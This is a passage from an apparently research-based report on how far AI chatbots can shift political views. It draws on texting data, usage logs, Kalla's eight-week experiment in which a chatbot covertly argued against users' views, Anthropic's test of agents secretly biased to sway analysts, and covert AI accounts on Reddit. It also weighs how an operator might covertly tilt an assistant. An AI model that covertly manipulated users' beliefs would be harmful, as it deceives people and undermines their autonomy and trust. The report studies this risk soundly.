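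The first estimate may also be too low, because the firm may have texted the same person more than once. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, said in July that 5–10% of people respond. By then the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. If every text had gone to a different person, at least 125,000 people should have replied. Perhaps most replies were too brief for the firm to count as conversations. Or perhaps it texted the same people several times and included the bot's own replies in the total. If the second explanation is right and every reply counted as a conversation, the firm texted 350,000 to 700,000 people to get the 35,000 conversations in October, an average of four to nine texts per person. The average shift among those people would then be 0.65 to 1.3 points, several times the first estimate.

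But that higher range counts anyone who sent a single reply as having had a full conversation. According to Santalucia, only 10–20% of the people who respond exchange ten or more texts. Multiplying that share by the response rate gives 0.5–2% of the people contacted. If these people moved by 13 points and no one else moved, the average shift would be between 0.07 and 0.26 points. This estimate is better because it is based on people instead of texts, and because ten texts are roughly comparable to the six exchanges in the experiment.

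The experiment and Convos involve a comparable number of messages, but the AI in the experiment wrote long replies, whereas Convos tells its bots to write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. When limited to short, slow messages, the AI only matched the coached debaters' 9.7 points. Using that figure instead of 13 lowers the range to between 0.05 and 0.19 points. People who reply to a campaign's text may also differ from paid participants. Some already support the candidate and others write back to complain, so the effect on them is unknown.

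These estimates cover one firm, which sends a tiny share of political texts. Washingtonian reports an estimate that Americans received about 15 billion political texts in 2022, or 50 for every phone in the country. If all of them had started conversations at Vector Political's rate, there would have been about 0.6 conversations per phone, enough to produce a large national effect. But this multiplies the firm's total by 5,000, so by the standard used here it is an assumption, not an extrapolation. There is also reason to expect the response rate to fall. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told KERA News that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. She thinks it can still raise turnout, but doubts that AI can rescue a channel people already hate. Sending more texts is easy, so the number of conversations depends mainly on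 how many people are still willing to answer.

### When people start the conversation themselves

Tappin's argument is less reassuring if AI changes how many people a persuader can reach. Advertisements, calls and texts interrupt people, whereas ChatGPT's users choose to open it and stay as long as they like. By July 2025 it had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each, according to OpenAI's figures as cited by Zu. If exposure matters most, the owner of such a service has an advantage that no texting firm can match, even if its chatbot is no more persuasive than anyone else's.

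Most of those messages have nothing to do with politics. Zu examined 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, drawn from three public collections, and used two AI models to classify what the users wrote. Political content appeared in 3.3% of conversations in WildChat, a collection from public ChatGPT services whose users agreed to let researchers publish their chats, and in 3.9% of those in LMSYS-Chat, which comes from a website for comparing models. The figure was 18.7% in ShareChat, which contains conversations that people chose to make public through a link. People may be more likely to share political conversations than other kinds. None of the collections is a representative sample of chatbot users or voters, but the first two are probably closer to ordinary private use.

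Even the 3.3% overstates how often people discuss subjects that matter to a campaign. A conversation counted as political if it contained a single political message, and the definition included help with official forms or a complaint to a government agency. In a hand-checked sample, human coders rejected 23% of the messages that the classifier had marked as political. Elections and voting accounted for only 4.8% of the political conversations in WildChat, or roughly one in 630 of all its conversations. The political share was 2.3% in North America and 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa.

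The conversations also look different from those in the experiments. Political conversations averaged about one and a half political messages each, counting those that Zu labelled by purpose, compared with six or seven exchanges in a persuasion study. About 65% of the political messages asked for information or an explanation, and only 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued a point. Users who ask for information might be less interested in a debate, but they might also be easier to influence, because someone who asks what a tax proposal would do lets the chatbot choose which consequences to mention. The persuasion experiments with fixed topics don't show which tendency is stronger.

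Events change the tone of these conversations more than their number. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, American users expressed more opinions and used more heated language, but didn't bring up politics much more often. The comparison covers the period just after a result, but a campaign would care more about the weeks before polling day.

Surveys also suggest that politics plays a modest role in how people use chatbots. A 2025 survey cited by Zu found that only a small minority of Americans used chatbots for news or political information, and in cross-national surveys published in 2026, such use was uneven and largely practical. These surveys may miss some exposure, because a person who asks a chatbot to summarise a court ruling might not count that as getting the news.

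The share of conversations that touch on a topic can understate the share of people reached over a longer period. If a user has ten conversations a week, each with an independent 3.3% chance of touching on politics, the chance of at least one political conversation is about 29% in the first week and 93% over eight weeks. Political conversations probably cluster among people who are interested in politics, so the true figures for a typical user would be lower. But a chatbot could plausibly discuss politics with a large part of its users over a year, even though nearly all their conversations are about something else. Reaching many of them on the same issue, several times and at length, is much harder.

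In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will still consume relatively little political news even when AI use is widespread, and that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its central claim is a forecast about habits that are still forming. Zu's figures fit that forecast but do not prove it.

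The same authors expect larger effects in two areas. AI makes it easier for groups with few resources to produce content and monitor what others are saying, and governments that control AI development may build their preferred narratives into it. The second possibility is close to Scenario B, with a state as the actor. It may matter that Zu found somewhat more political content in conversations from authoritarian countries (4.0%) than from democracies (3.1%). People in authoritarian countries could be using chatbots in place of scarce or censored news. But the people who get access to ChatGPT in such countries are unusual, so the difference may only reflect who they are.

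### How the routes compare

Each route to an audience has some data behind it, but the data measure different things.

| Route | Best available figure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Paid advertising | 0.9% of people who saw a Meta advertisement typed at least two statements (Chen and colleagues) | How people respond when a party places the advertisement |
| Text messages | 1.2 conversations per 100 texts (CBS News); 0.5–2% of people contacted exchange ten or more texts (from rates in KERA News) | How many people the firm contacted, and whether they changed their minds |
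| AI phone calls | Nearly everyone hung up in a test of almost 1,000 calls (DT Next) | Whether newer voice systems do better |
| Social media accounts | Politics made up 6%, later under 3%, of Facebook's feed (Zu) | How many people see or answer accounts run by AI |
| The assistant people already use | 700 million weekly ChatGPT users; politics in 3.3–3.9% of conversations in the two collections not based on shared links (Zu) | What share of users discuss a given issue, and for how long |

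In both advertising and texting, roughly one contact in a hundred leads to something like a conversation. One figure comes from academics who offered a dollar, the other from a firm with a product to sell. Their definitions differ too much for the agreement to mean much, and two small sources can't establish a general rule. Still, anyone who proposes that a campaign could hold long conversations with a tenth of the electorate needs to explain why its response rate would be about ten times higher, or why repeated attempts would keep getting responses from new people.

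A social media post can also influence people who never reply to it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI writes a growing share of posts and that users summon chatbots into public arguments. One such argument might have thousands of onlookers, but they would mostly read short texts at their own pace. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, reading a message had only about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, even when participants were paid to read it. The experiments did not measure how somebody else's exchange with an AI affects onlookers. An operator also needs accounts that can pass identity checks and avoid removal by the platform.

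The assistant is the only route that already has both a very large audience and people willing to type several messages in a row. The decisive number for Scenario B is the share of regular users who would discuss the chosen policy within a year. If a full persuasive conversation raised a user's agreement by about ten points and none of the effect faded, half of all regular users would need to have one to raise average agreement by five points. (Scenario B counts supporters instead of average agreement, so the share needed could be higher or lower.) That many users probably won't bring up one policy on their own. The operator could have the assistant raise the subject uninvited, but that would make the tilt easier to notice. It could also have the assistant slip the argument into answers about other things, but that might have a much smaller effect. A company could use its own logs to estimate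 how many users bring up the policy unprompted. The public collections of conversations don't follow a representative set of users over a year.

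## Checking whether the effect appears outside paid surveys

Response rates and usage logs show how many people might talk to a persuasive AI, but not whether those people would change their minds as readily as participants in a paid survey. Few researchers have checked this. A field experiment requires a chatbot that people use for their own purposes, weeks of waiting, and a very large sample, because the effects may be small.

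### What changes when nobody is paid to listen

Most research on AI persuasion studies attitude change under what Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) call "enforced exposure" in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. The phrase is a little strong, since participants in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues typically stayed longer than they had to. But they had set aside the time for a paid task. Someone who opens a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet will probably steer back to the spreadsheet if the chatbot brings up tax policy.

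Survey participants have also agreed, at least loosely, to discuss the subject. Lin and colleagues recruited theirs on online gig-work platforms and told them in advance that they would talk to an AI, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). People with fixed opinions and no patience for argument may never sign up. Those who sign up hear one side for ten minutes or so and then answer questions straight away, before they can hear the other side from the news or their family. Some may also guess what the researchers hope to find and shade their answers to be agreeable. Politeness can't explain all of the effect, because AI conversations also got people to sign petitions and give money, but it could inflate the shifts measured on an opinion scale. David Rand, a senior author on the election experiments, also told the news agency AFP that voting intentions are not votes.

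This suggests that surveys overstate the effect, but they could also understate it. A participant talks once to a chatbot they have no reason to trust, while a regular user may consult the same assistant every day for years and come to rely on it. People may also resist an argument less when it is part of a helpful answer than when it comes from an obvious advocate. Researchers can only find out whether surveys overstate or understate the effect by measuring it in ordinary use.

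### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

The closest test so far is Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, had also worked on the survey experiments by Chen and colleagues, so he was checking whether a kind of result he had helped find would hold up elsewhere.

Kalla randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that behaved normally until the conversation turned to a particular economic policy, when it argued against the person's initial view without disclosing that it was doing so. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them. Kalla registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking result after seeing the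 data.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shift was 1 percentage point from stealth persuasion and 21 points from the overt conversation.

The overt conversation makes this experiment much more informative than a test of stealth alone, because it rules out stubborn participants, or an issue on which nobody changes their mind, as the reason for the small effect. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, and those who had the overt conversation moved about as far as participants in earlier surveys (21 points, compared with the 20.3 that *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found for college tuition). The difference between the groups must therefore come from how people encountered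 the argument rather than from differences in who was in each group.

This experiment comes closer than any other to Scenario B, in which a chatbot's owner covertly biases it on one issue. The main difference is that participants used a researcher's chatbot, which people may use for fewer things and trust less than an assistant they chose themselves.

### Too few openings or too weak an argument

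Kalla's abstract doesn't include a margin of error or the number of times the policy came up, and readers need both to interpret the result.

The figures from Zu's collections of conversations suggest that openings were rare. Suppose a participant had ten conversations a week, or 80 over the period. If 3.3% were political, the participant would have had two or three political conversations. If a fifth of those touched on the chosen policy, which seems high, the chatbot would have had about one opening for every two participants. Many people in the stealth group may therefore have received no persuasive messages.

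Two different situations would produce the same average. In one, about one participant in eleven discussed the policy at length and shifted their views as much as people did in the overt conversation, while everyone else's views stayed the same. In the other, every participant heard the argument but shifted only a tenth as much, because a remark slipped into an answer about something else is much less persuasive than a sustained case. If the chatbot had too few openings, an operator could get a larger effect by having it bring the subject up. If being covert made the argument weaker, more openings would help less, and arguing at length would reveal the attempt to persuade.

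Usage logs would help to separate these explanations, but comparing users who brought up the policy with users who didn't would mislead, because the two groups differ to begin with. A better design would add a group whose chatbot raises the policy unprompted, say once a week, and record how many users change the subject, complain or leave.

Two other experiments give some support to the idea that openings were the problem. In one, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, Anthropic asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative using its coding agent. The analysts made four choices about method, each between two defensible options, and the researchers had secretly given each agent a preference by tossing a coin. When the agent favoured the option an analyst had initially rejected, the analyst switched 60%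 of the time, compared with 6% when the agent agreed with them. Afterwards, 52% of the analysts regarded the final recommendation as more their own than the AI's, but the agents had swayed these analysts about as much as the others.

The topic was certain to come up in that experiment because it was the analysts' job. The analysts also had far less reason to resist than a voter does, since they had no lifelong loyalty to one way of weighting farm data. Anthropic also deliberately made the agents' preferences stronger than normal. The agents had less influence on the question with the most at stake, which was whether to expand the programme. On that question, 54% of analysts favoured expansion when the agent did, and 36% when the agent advised against it.

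The other experiment took place on Reddit. In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post comments on a forum where people state an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. The users did not know the accounts were AI. According to the researchers, users credited the AI comments with changing their view three to six times as often as they credited human comments. The project ended after an ethical backlash and the results never went through peer review, so they deserve limited weight. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the AI accounts' tactics, still lists the researchers as anonymous. If the result is right, covert AI can persuade people outside a paid survey, at least when they have asked for an argument, which few people do when they use a chatbot for everyday tasks.

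Fading may also account for part of Kalla's gap. Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If stealth arguments faded at a similar rate and were spread evenly over the eight weeks, a little under half of their combined effect would have been left at the end, which would explain a twofold difference but not a tenfold one.

### Whether the effect differs from zero

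If the groups were equal, each had about 1,050 people. Without adjusting for participants' initial answers, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about ±0.085 standard deviations. If those answers correlated at 0.8 with the final ones, adjusting for them would shrink the margin to about ±0.05, and the plausible range for the stealth effect would run from −0.02 to 0.085.

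That range includes zero. It would exclude zero only if the starting answers predicted the final ones almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.9, or if the groups were arranged more favourably than this calculation assumes. So it is safest to describe the 0.034 effect as small and possibly zero. But the top of the range is about a quarter of the effect of an overt conversation, so an experiment of this size also couldn't rule out a stealth effect two or three times larger than the estimate.

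### What one percentage point could do

Kalla concludes that survey experiments "likely overstate the persuasive risk AI poses to democracies", because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. This is a good reason not to apply a survey effect to a whole population, but it doesn't make the surveys wrong, since they measure the effect per person exposed. Kalla's stealth figure is an average over everyone who used the chatbot, including those who never mentioned the policy, and it already reflects some fading of the effect and any opposing arguments people met over the eight weeks. Converting it to a population-level effect only requires multiplying it by the share of the population that uses the chatbot.

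Someone more worried could argue from the same result that a true effect of one percentage point might be enough to change who wins, because some elections are decided by less. In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia by about a quarter of a point. A popular assistant has hundreds of millions of users, and its owner would pay almost nothing extra to bias its answers.

Kalla's chatbot complicates this because it argued against each person's prior view, pushing supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other. If 500 of 1,000 users support a policy and 500 oppose it, shifting both sides by one percentage point turns five opponents into supporters and five supporters into opponents, so total support stays at 500. An operator trying to raise support would push everyone the same way. It would gain the five converts without losing existing supporters, which raises support among all users by only half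 a percentage point. It might gain a little more by keeping wavering supporters from changing their minds, or by making them more likely to vote, but Kalla's design can't measure how much.

Votes for well-known politicians are also harder to move than views on a policy. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, openly partisan chatbots raised a candidate's share of intended votes by 1.4 to 2.1 points, about a tenth of the 21-point shift in Kalla's overt conversation. If stealth persuasion is also a tenth as effective on votes, a one-point shift on a policy becomes a shift of roughly 0.1 points on a vote. With half of all voters using the chatbot, its owner's candidate would gain about 0.05 points. Each switched vote also takes one from the opponent, so the gap between the candidates would change by 0.1 points, which would not have been enough even in Georgia.

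The half-point gain among users applies directly to a referendum on a policy that few people have thought about. If half of the voters use the chatbot, support rises by a quarter of a point and the gap between the two sides changes by half a point. Referendums are rarely that close, but some are. It is therefore reasonable to worry about close votes in this kind of contest, provided that the effect is real.

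Scenario B requires a larger effect, a five-point rise in support among regular users within a year. If nothing faded and the effect kept building at one point every eight weeks, it would reach 6.5 points in a year, or a little over three after the halving for direction. If persuasion instead kept fading at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found over the first month, new arguments would soon do little more than replace old ones, and the total would level off at about 1.2 points before any halving. Eight weeks is too short to tell which would happen, but starting from Kalla's best estimate, the effect would fall short of five points in one direction either way. An operator would need more openings, stronger arguments or both.

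### What ChatGPT told voters in the 2026 midterms

A chatbot can give different voters different answers without anyone secretly modifying it. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. Each user installed a browser extension that sent the same election questions through their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale.

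*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations when memory was on. Memory changed an answer's slant by only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale beyond the variation between repeated answers. The difference was mostly in what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in just 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

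This tilt runs in the opposite direction from the one in Kalla's experiment. It pulls Democrats and Republicans towards their own parties, so much of any effect on the overall vote cancels out. But the researchers measured answers to questions they had chosen, not people's opinions. Eight weeks with a chatbot built to argue against people's views moved those views by only 0.034 standard deviations in total, so an accidental tilt this slight is unlikely to change many votes.

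A repeat of the audit a week after the election is more relevant to Scenario B, because it shows how quickly a chatbot's political answers can change. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that before the vote, 78% of answers to questions about how to vote cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. Afterwards, none did. When users asked whom they should have voted for based on a priority such as the cost of childcare, ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and most of those candidates were Democrats. Some of the change may be because the questions were now in the past tense. Still, millions of users could have received different political advice from one week to the next without any public announcement, and outsiders know about it only because a research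 team happened to ask the same questions twice.

### What campaigns and platforms achieved before chatbots

Kalla's one-point effect is far smaller than the 21 points from an overt conversation, but it compares better with what campaigns achieved in the field before AI. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. The experiments tested whether canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising changed which candidate Americans chose in general elections. The best estimate of the average effect was zero.

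Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions. First, campaigns appeared to persuade people when they made contact long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded before the vote. Most AI persuasion experiments measure opinions within minutes, and many take place far from any election, so they resemble this exception much more than the general finding. The second exception arose when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. AI could make that situation more common if it made such voters cheaper to find.

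The average of zero doesn't prove that a chatbot would fail too. Canvassers get only a minute or two on a doorstep, and leaflets often go straight into the bin, so these experiments reflect how hard it is to get people's attention as well as how hard it is to change their minds. An AI that held attention better than a leaflet could do better than zero. But anyone claiming this would need to show it in the field, because ordinary campaign messages also persuade people in surveys. The short video in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* raised support for lower tuition by 13.5 points, and no campaign gets anything like that from an advertisement in a real election.

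*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of digital advertising. The $8.9 million programme ran social media advertisements for eight months before the 2020 presidential election and tried to turn people in five battleground states against Donald Trump and towards Joe Biden. Average turnout did not change detectably. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, and the difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant. If the groups were equally large, the campaign gained about one net vote through turnout for every 290 people it targeted.

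Experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the same election come closer to Scenario B because they tested the platforms themselves, which people use by choice, as they do the scenario's assistant. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, paid some users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. The effects on polarisation, views of the candidates, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were all close to zero, with narrow margins of error. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Trump, but that estimate did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

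Other teams changed what people saw while they stayed on the platform. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking of posts with a chronological feed for three months. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the content people saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change measurably affected people's political attitudes.

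These results make it less likely that adjusting a popular service for a few weeks would transform its users' politics. But they are a limited guide to AI, partly because none of the experiments had the platform argue for one side, as the owner in Scenario B would. Each experiment also changed the experience of only a few thousand people, while everyone around them carried on as before. If a platform changes what a whole country talks about, people who leave it are still exposed to that change, so comparing them with people who stay would miss the effect.

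### How large an effect must be before anyone notices

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, the number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly

*3.92 ÷ (effect as a fraction)²*

Because the formula squares the effect, detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

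| True effect (percentage points) | People needed in each group | Where an effect of this size appears |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 89 | One overt conversation (Kalla) |
| 5 | 1,568 | The change required in Scenario B |
| 1 | 39,200 | Eight weeks of stealth (Kalla); the change required in Scenario A |
| 0.1 | 3.9 million | The estimate above for stealth persuasion on a well-known candidate |

Asking the same people before and after reduces the number of participants needed. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, researchers need only 36% as many, so about 14,000 per group could detect a one-point effect. That is still more than 13 times the size of Kalla's groups. Experiments designed for larger effects would miss one this small. In 2026, for example, researchers paid 625 ChatGPT users to take part in a study of giving up AI assistants for two weeks, according to iProfesional's *Un experimento sin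 ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad*. They measured loneliness rather than political views, and chose a sample large enough to detect effects of at least 0.3. The same design would suit a study of whether assistants change political views, but it would need many more people, because an effect like Kalla's is about a ninth of 0.3.

Aggarwal and colleagues could afford to study two million people because American states keep public records of who voted. Those records don't show whom anyone voted for, so measuring a change in vote choice means surveying people, which is expensive at this scale.

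Small effects are even harder to detect outside an experiment because there is no control group. This matters for the argument that AI persuasion would already be visible if it worked, which Tadepalli (2026) makes in detail in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* By his account, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Few voters answered the chatbots that texted them. Abroad, none of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale measuring their spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying.

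The advertising figures are weaker evidence than they look. They concern advertisements made with AI, while the experiments in which AI beat human experts involved conversations. Comparing election results with polls can only reveal a change that came too late for pollsters to catch, because anything that built up over the summer would already be in the polls. Even a late swing would be hard to find. The polls underestimated Democrats by four points. If the advertisements gained Republicans one point, the error would have been five points without them, and nobody knows which error to expect. Since polls can miss by four points for other reasons, an effect has to be at least that large to stand out.

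Tadepalli's evidence on influence operations has a different weakness, since OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch. He also says he sees plenty of bot accounts on Twitter and no sign that they persuade anyone, but a reader who found a post convincing would be less likely to suspect that a bot wrote it. Still, it would be odd if several governments had been running successful campaigns for years and only the failures had come to light.

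Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reached a similar conclusion about earlier elections, chiefly those of 2024, in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They reviewed the evidence on generative AI and judged that fears of a large effect had been overblown, partly because it is hard to change people's votes with any technology. Their review covers more countries than Tadepalli's essay, so its conclusion is less likely to reflect local circumstances. But much of the evidence from 2024 concerns fake images and mass-produced text, and the models were weaker than those that later beat champion debaters.

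The lack of reported effects is evidence against large shifts, though not against a shift of half a point, which would have gone unnoticed. If AI had moved even a third of American voters by 13 points in one direction, the national result would have shifted by more than four points, and campaigns, pollsters and journalists would all have had reason to look for the cause. Anyone who claims that AI already sways elections on that scale has to explain why nobody found it.

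The lack of a visible effect doesn't show that the survey experiments got the effect per person wrong. The response rates for campaign texts imply an average shift of a fraction of a point among the people contacted, even if everyone who held a long conversation moved as far as survey participants did, so there was no reason to expect a visible effect. Tadepalli presents its absence as a failure of the studies to predict the real world, but his subtitle, "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen", fits the explanation from low response rates better than his argument does.

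He also sets aside AI control of a platform because he is interested in direct argument. The midterms therefore provide little evidence about Scenario B. A company with hundreds of millions of users could assign a few million of them to each version of its chatbot and detect a change of a tenth of a point caused by a tilt. Outsiders who have only polls and election results would probably miss a change of a full point.

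## Measuring how long a changed belief lasts and what it costs

Most of the experiments described so far measured opinions within minutes of a conversation. To find out whether a change lasts, researchers ask the same people the original question again weeks or months later.

Retention is the effect at a later date divided by the immediate effect. Both effects have a margin of error, so the ratio is less certain than either.

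### Who answers the second survey

Some participants drop out before the follow-up. The first experiment by Chen and colleagues had 5,150 participants in December 2024, and about a third of them were missing five weeks later, when 3,412 answered again. About 35% of the people who had talked to a chatbot dropped out, compared with 32% of the placebo group. If opinion was evenly split and all the extra missing people would have answered the same way, this difference could have shifted the five-week result by about two percentage points in either direction, which is large relative to an effect of around five points. There is no sign that this happened, and the people who returned had similar politics, age and sex in every group.

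Even with equal losses, the people who return may differ from those who don't. Here, those who returned were about two years older on average and more often white than the original sample. If people who reliably answer surveys also remember arguments better, the retention figure is too high for everyone else.

The ratio can also mislead if its two effects are measured on different people. Chen and colleagues' immediate effect covers nearly everyone who took part, while the later one covers only those who returned. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this in their 2026 experiments by estimating both effects from the same conversations. They wrote to their participants in September 2026, and 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 people from the opinion studies answered, a good response after a gap of typically ten months. People who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as people who had talked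 to a human. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, so they had more freedom than usual in how to analyse it.

### What remains after two weeks, a month and ten months

Some effects seem not to have faded at all after two weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect was the same size 14 days later. However, the study had only 400 participants, and its margin of error is compatible with a loss of nearly half the effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot's influence on moral judgments was slightly larger after two weeks than on the day of the conversation, but the study had only about 50 participants, and the later result was barely distinguishable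 from chance.

Studies of political views with longer gaps before the follow-up found much more fading. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in one set of conversations and 42% in another. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's effect on an index of three immigration questions fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale over five weeks, so 57% remained. Given the margins of error, the true share could be from about 40% to 75%.

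The two results are closer than they look, because the share of the effect that remained depends on how researchers score the answers. When Chen and colleagues counted only whether people supported each policy, 37% to 45% of the effect remained.

The next longest follow-up came from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), which Hackenburg and colleagues cite as evidence that such effects can last two months. In that study, however, the AI was arguing people out of a conspiracy theory. Someone who learns why a particular claim is false may have less reason to return to their earlier view than someone who has heard one side of an argument about taxes.

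The 2026 follow-up covers a much longer period. Among people who answered both times, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

| Study | Outcome | Time since conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility* | Readiness to accept that one may be wrong | 2 weeks | About 100% |
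| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Policy views | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Views on immigration policy | 5 weeks | 57% on a scale; 37–45% on yes-or-no support |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Belief still reduced |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI | Policy views | 5–10 months | 14% |
| The same, human persuaders | Policy views | 5–10 months | 5%, indistinguishable from zero |
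| The same, AI and canvassers | Charitable donation | 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

A claim that "the effect lasts" therefore means little without a length of time. It would also be wrong to assume that the first month's rate of loss continues. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, far less than the measured 14% or even the 3% at the bottom of its confidence interval. Most of the loss seems to come early, and what survives the first weeks fades more slowly. This fits Zaller's argument that people answer surveys with whatever ideas are freshest in their minds. But the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models, so how the effect fades between them is a guess.

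The ten-month result also gives some reason to doubt that participants were only being polite to the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is hard to see why someone would still give a polite answer most of a year later. That argument applies to the 1.9 points that remained, but politeness could still account for some of the 11 points that disappeared.

Durability matters less when a persuader wants a single act, such as a signature or a payment, than when it wants people to hold a view until election day. People who had talked to an AI or a canvasser about Save the Children received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither group gave detectably more of it than the control group. That might not matter to the charity, because it had already received the first gift.

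### Whether another conversation restores the effect

If a changed belief fades, a persuader could try talking to the person again. The best-known attempt to study this is the Talk2AI project. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk to an AI once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed the same topic every week, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After every conversation, they rated how strongly they held their original arguments and how much their opinion had changed.

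Most participants stayed close to their original opinions. People who trusted AI more reported more change, which is the basis for the claim in the title. But participants judged this change themselves, and Carrillo and colleagues interpret the answers mainly as showing how influenced participants felt.

The design can't show whether repetition works. Everybody talked to an AI about their topic, so there was no control group, and nobody answered questions after the fourth week. The website also put the AI at an unusual disadvantage by offering participants ready-made replies, such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", in the first three rounds of each conversation. Of the 2,545 people invited, only 814 completed all four conversations, and those who left may have included people who found the arguments irritating.

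Participants in Kalla's eight-week experiment used a chatbot repeatedly, but the policy may have come up so rarely that many of them never heard the argument. So nobody yet knows whether a second conversation restores the effect of the first, adds to it or does nothing. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to no persuasive conversation, one, or four a month apart, and questioning all of them six months after the last conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues call for this kind of research.

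### Chatbots against campaign videos

Retention also affects the price of persuasion, since a campaign that loses most of its converts has to pay to persuade more people. The main published estimate of that price comes from Chen and colleagues, who combined two survey experiments with a simulation of what persuasion would cost outside a survey.

In the first experiment, one group watched an unrelated video, and another watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for lower college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Two other groups discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which presented itself as an AI to one group and as a human to the other. The researchers based its instructions on training materials for door-to-door canvassers. In a typical conversation, the participant wrote about 100 words and the chatbot wrote about 260.

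The teacher moved the immigration index by 0.349 points immediately and 0.196 after five weeks, almost exactly as much as the chatbot. The similar fading suggests that conversation with an AI doesn't make a changed view last longer than a good video on the same subject does. The chatbot's effect was the same when it claimed to be human.

A three-minute video is longer than most political advertisements, so the second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It ran in March 2025 with 5,267 participants and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives the increase in the share of people who supported each position, in percentage points.

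| Position | Chatbot | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| No increase in the federal minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Transgender people may use the restroom that matches their gender | 6.0 | 9.8 |

Across the three issues, the chatbot and the advertisements performed almost equally on this measure, and the advertisements did slightly better on the full five-point scale. The researchers measured these effects only immediately afterward, so their evidence on durability comes entirely from the first experiment, which covered a single issue.

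### Where the estimate of $48 to $74 comes from

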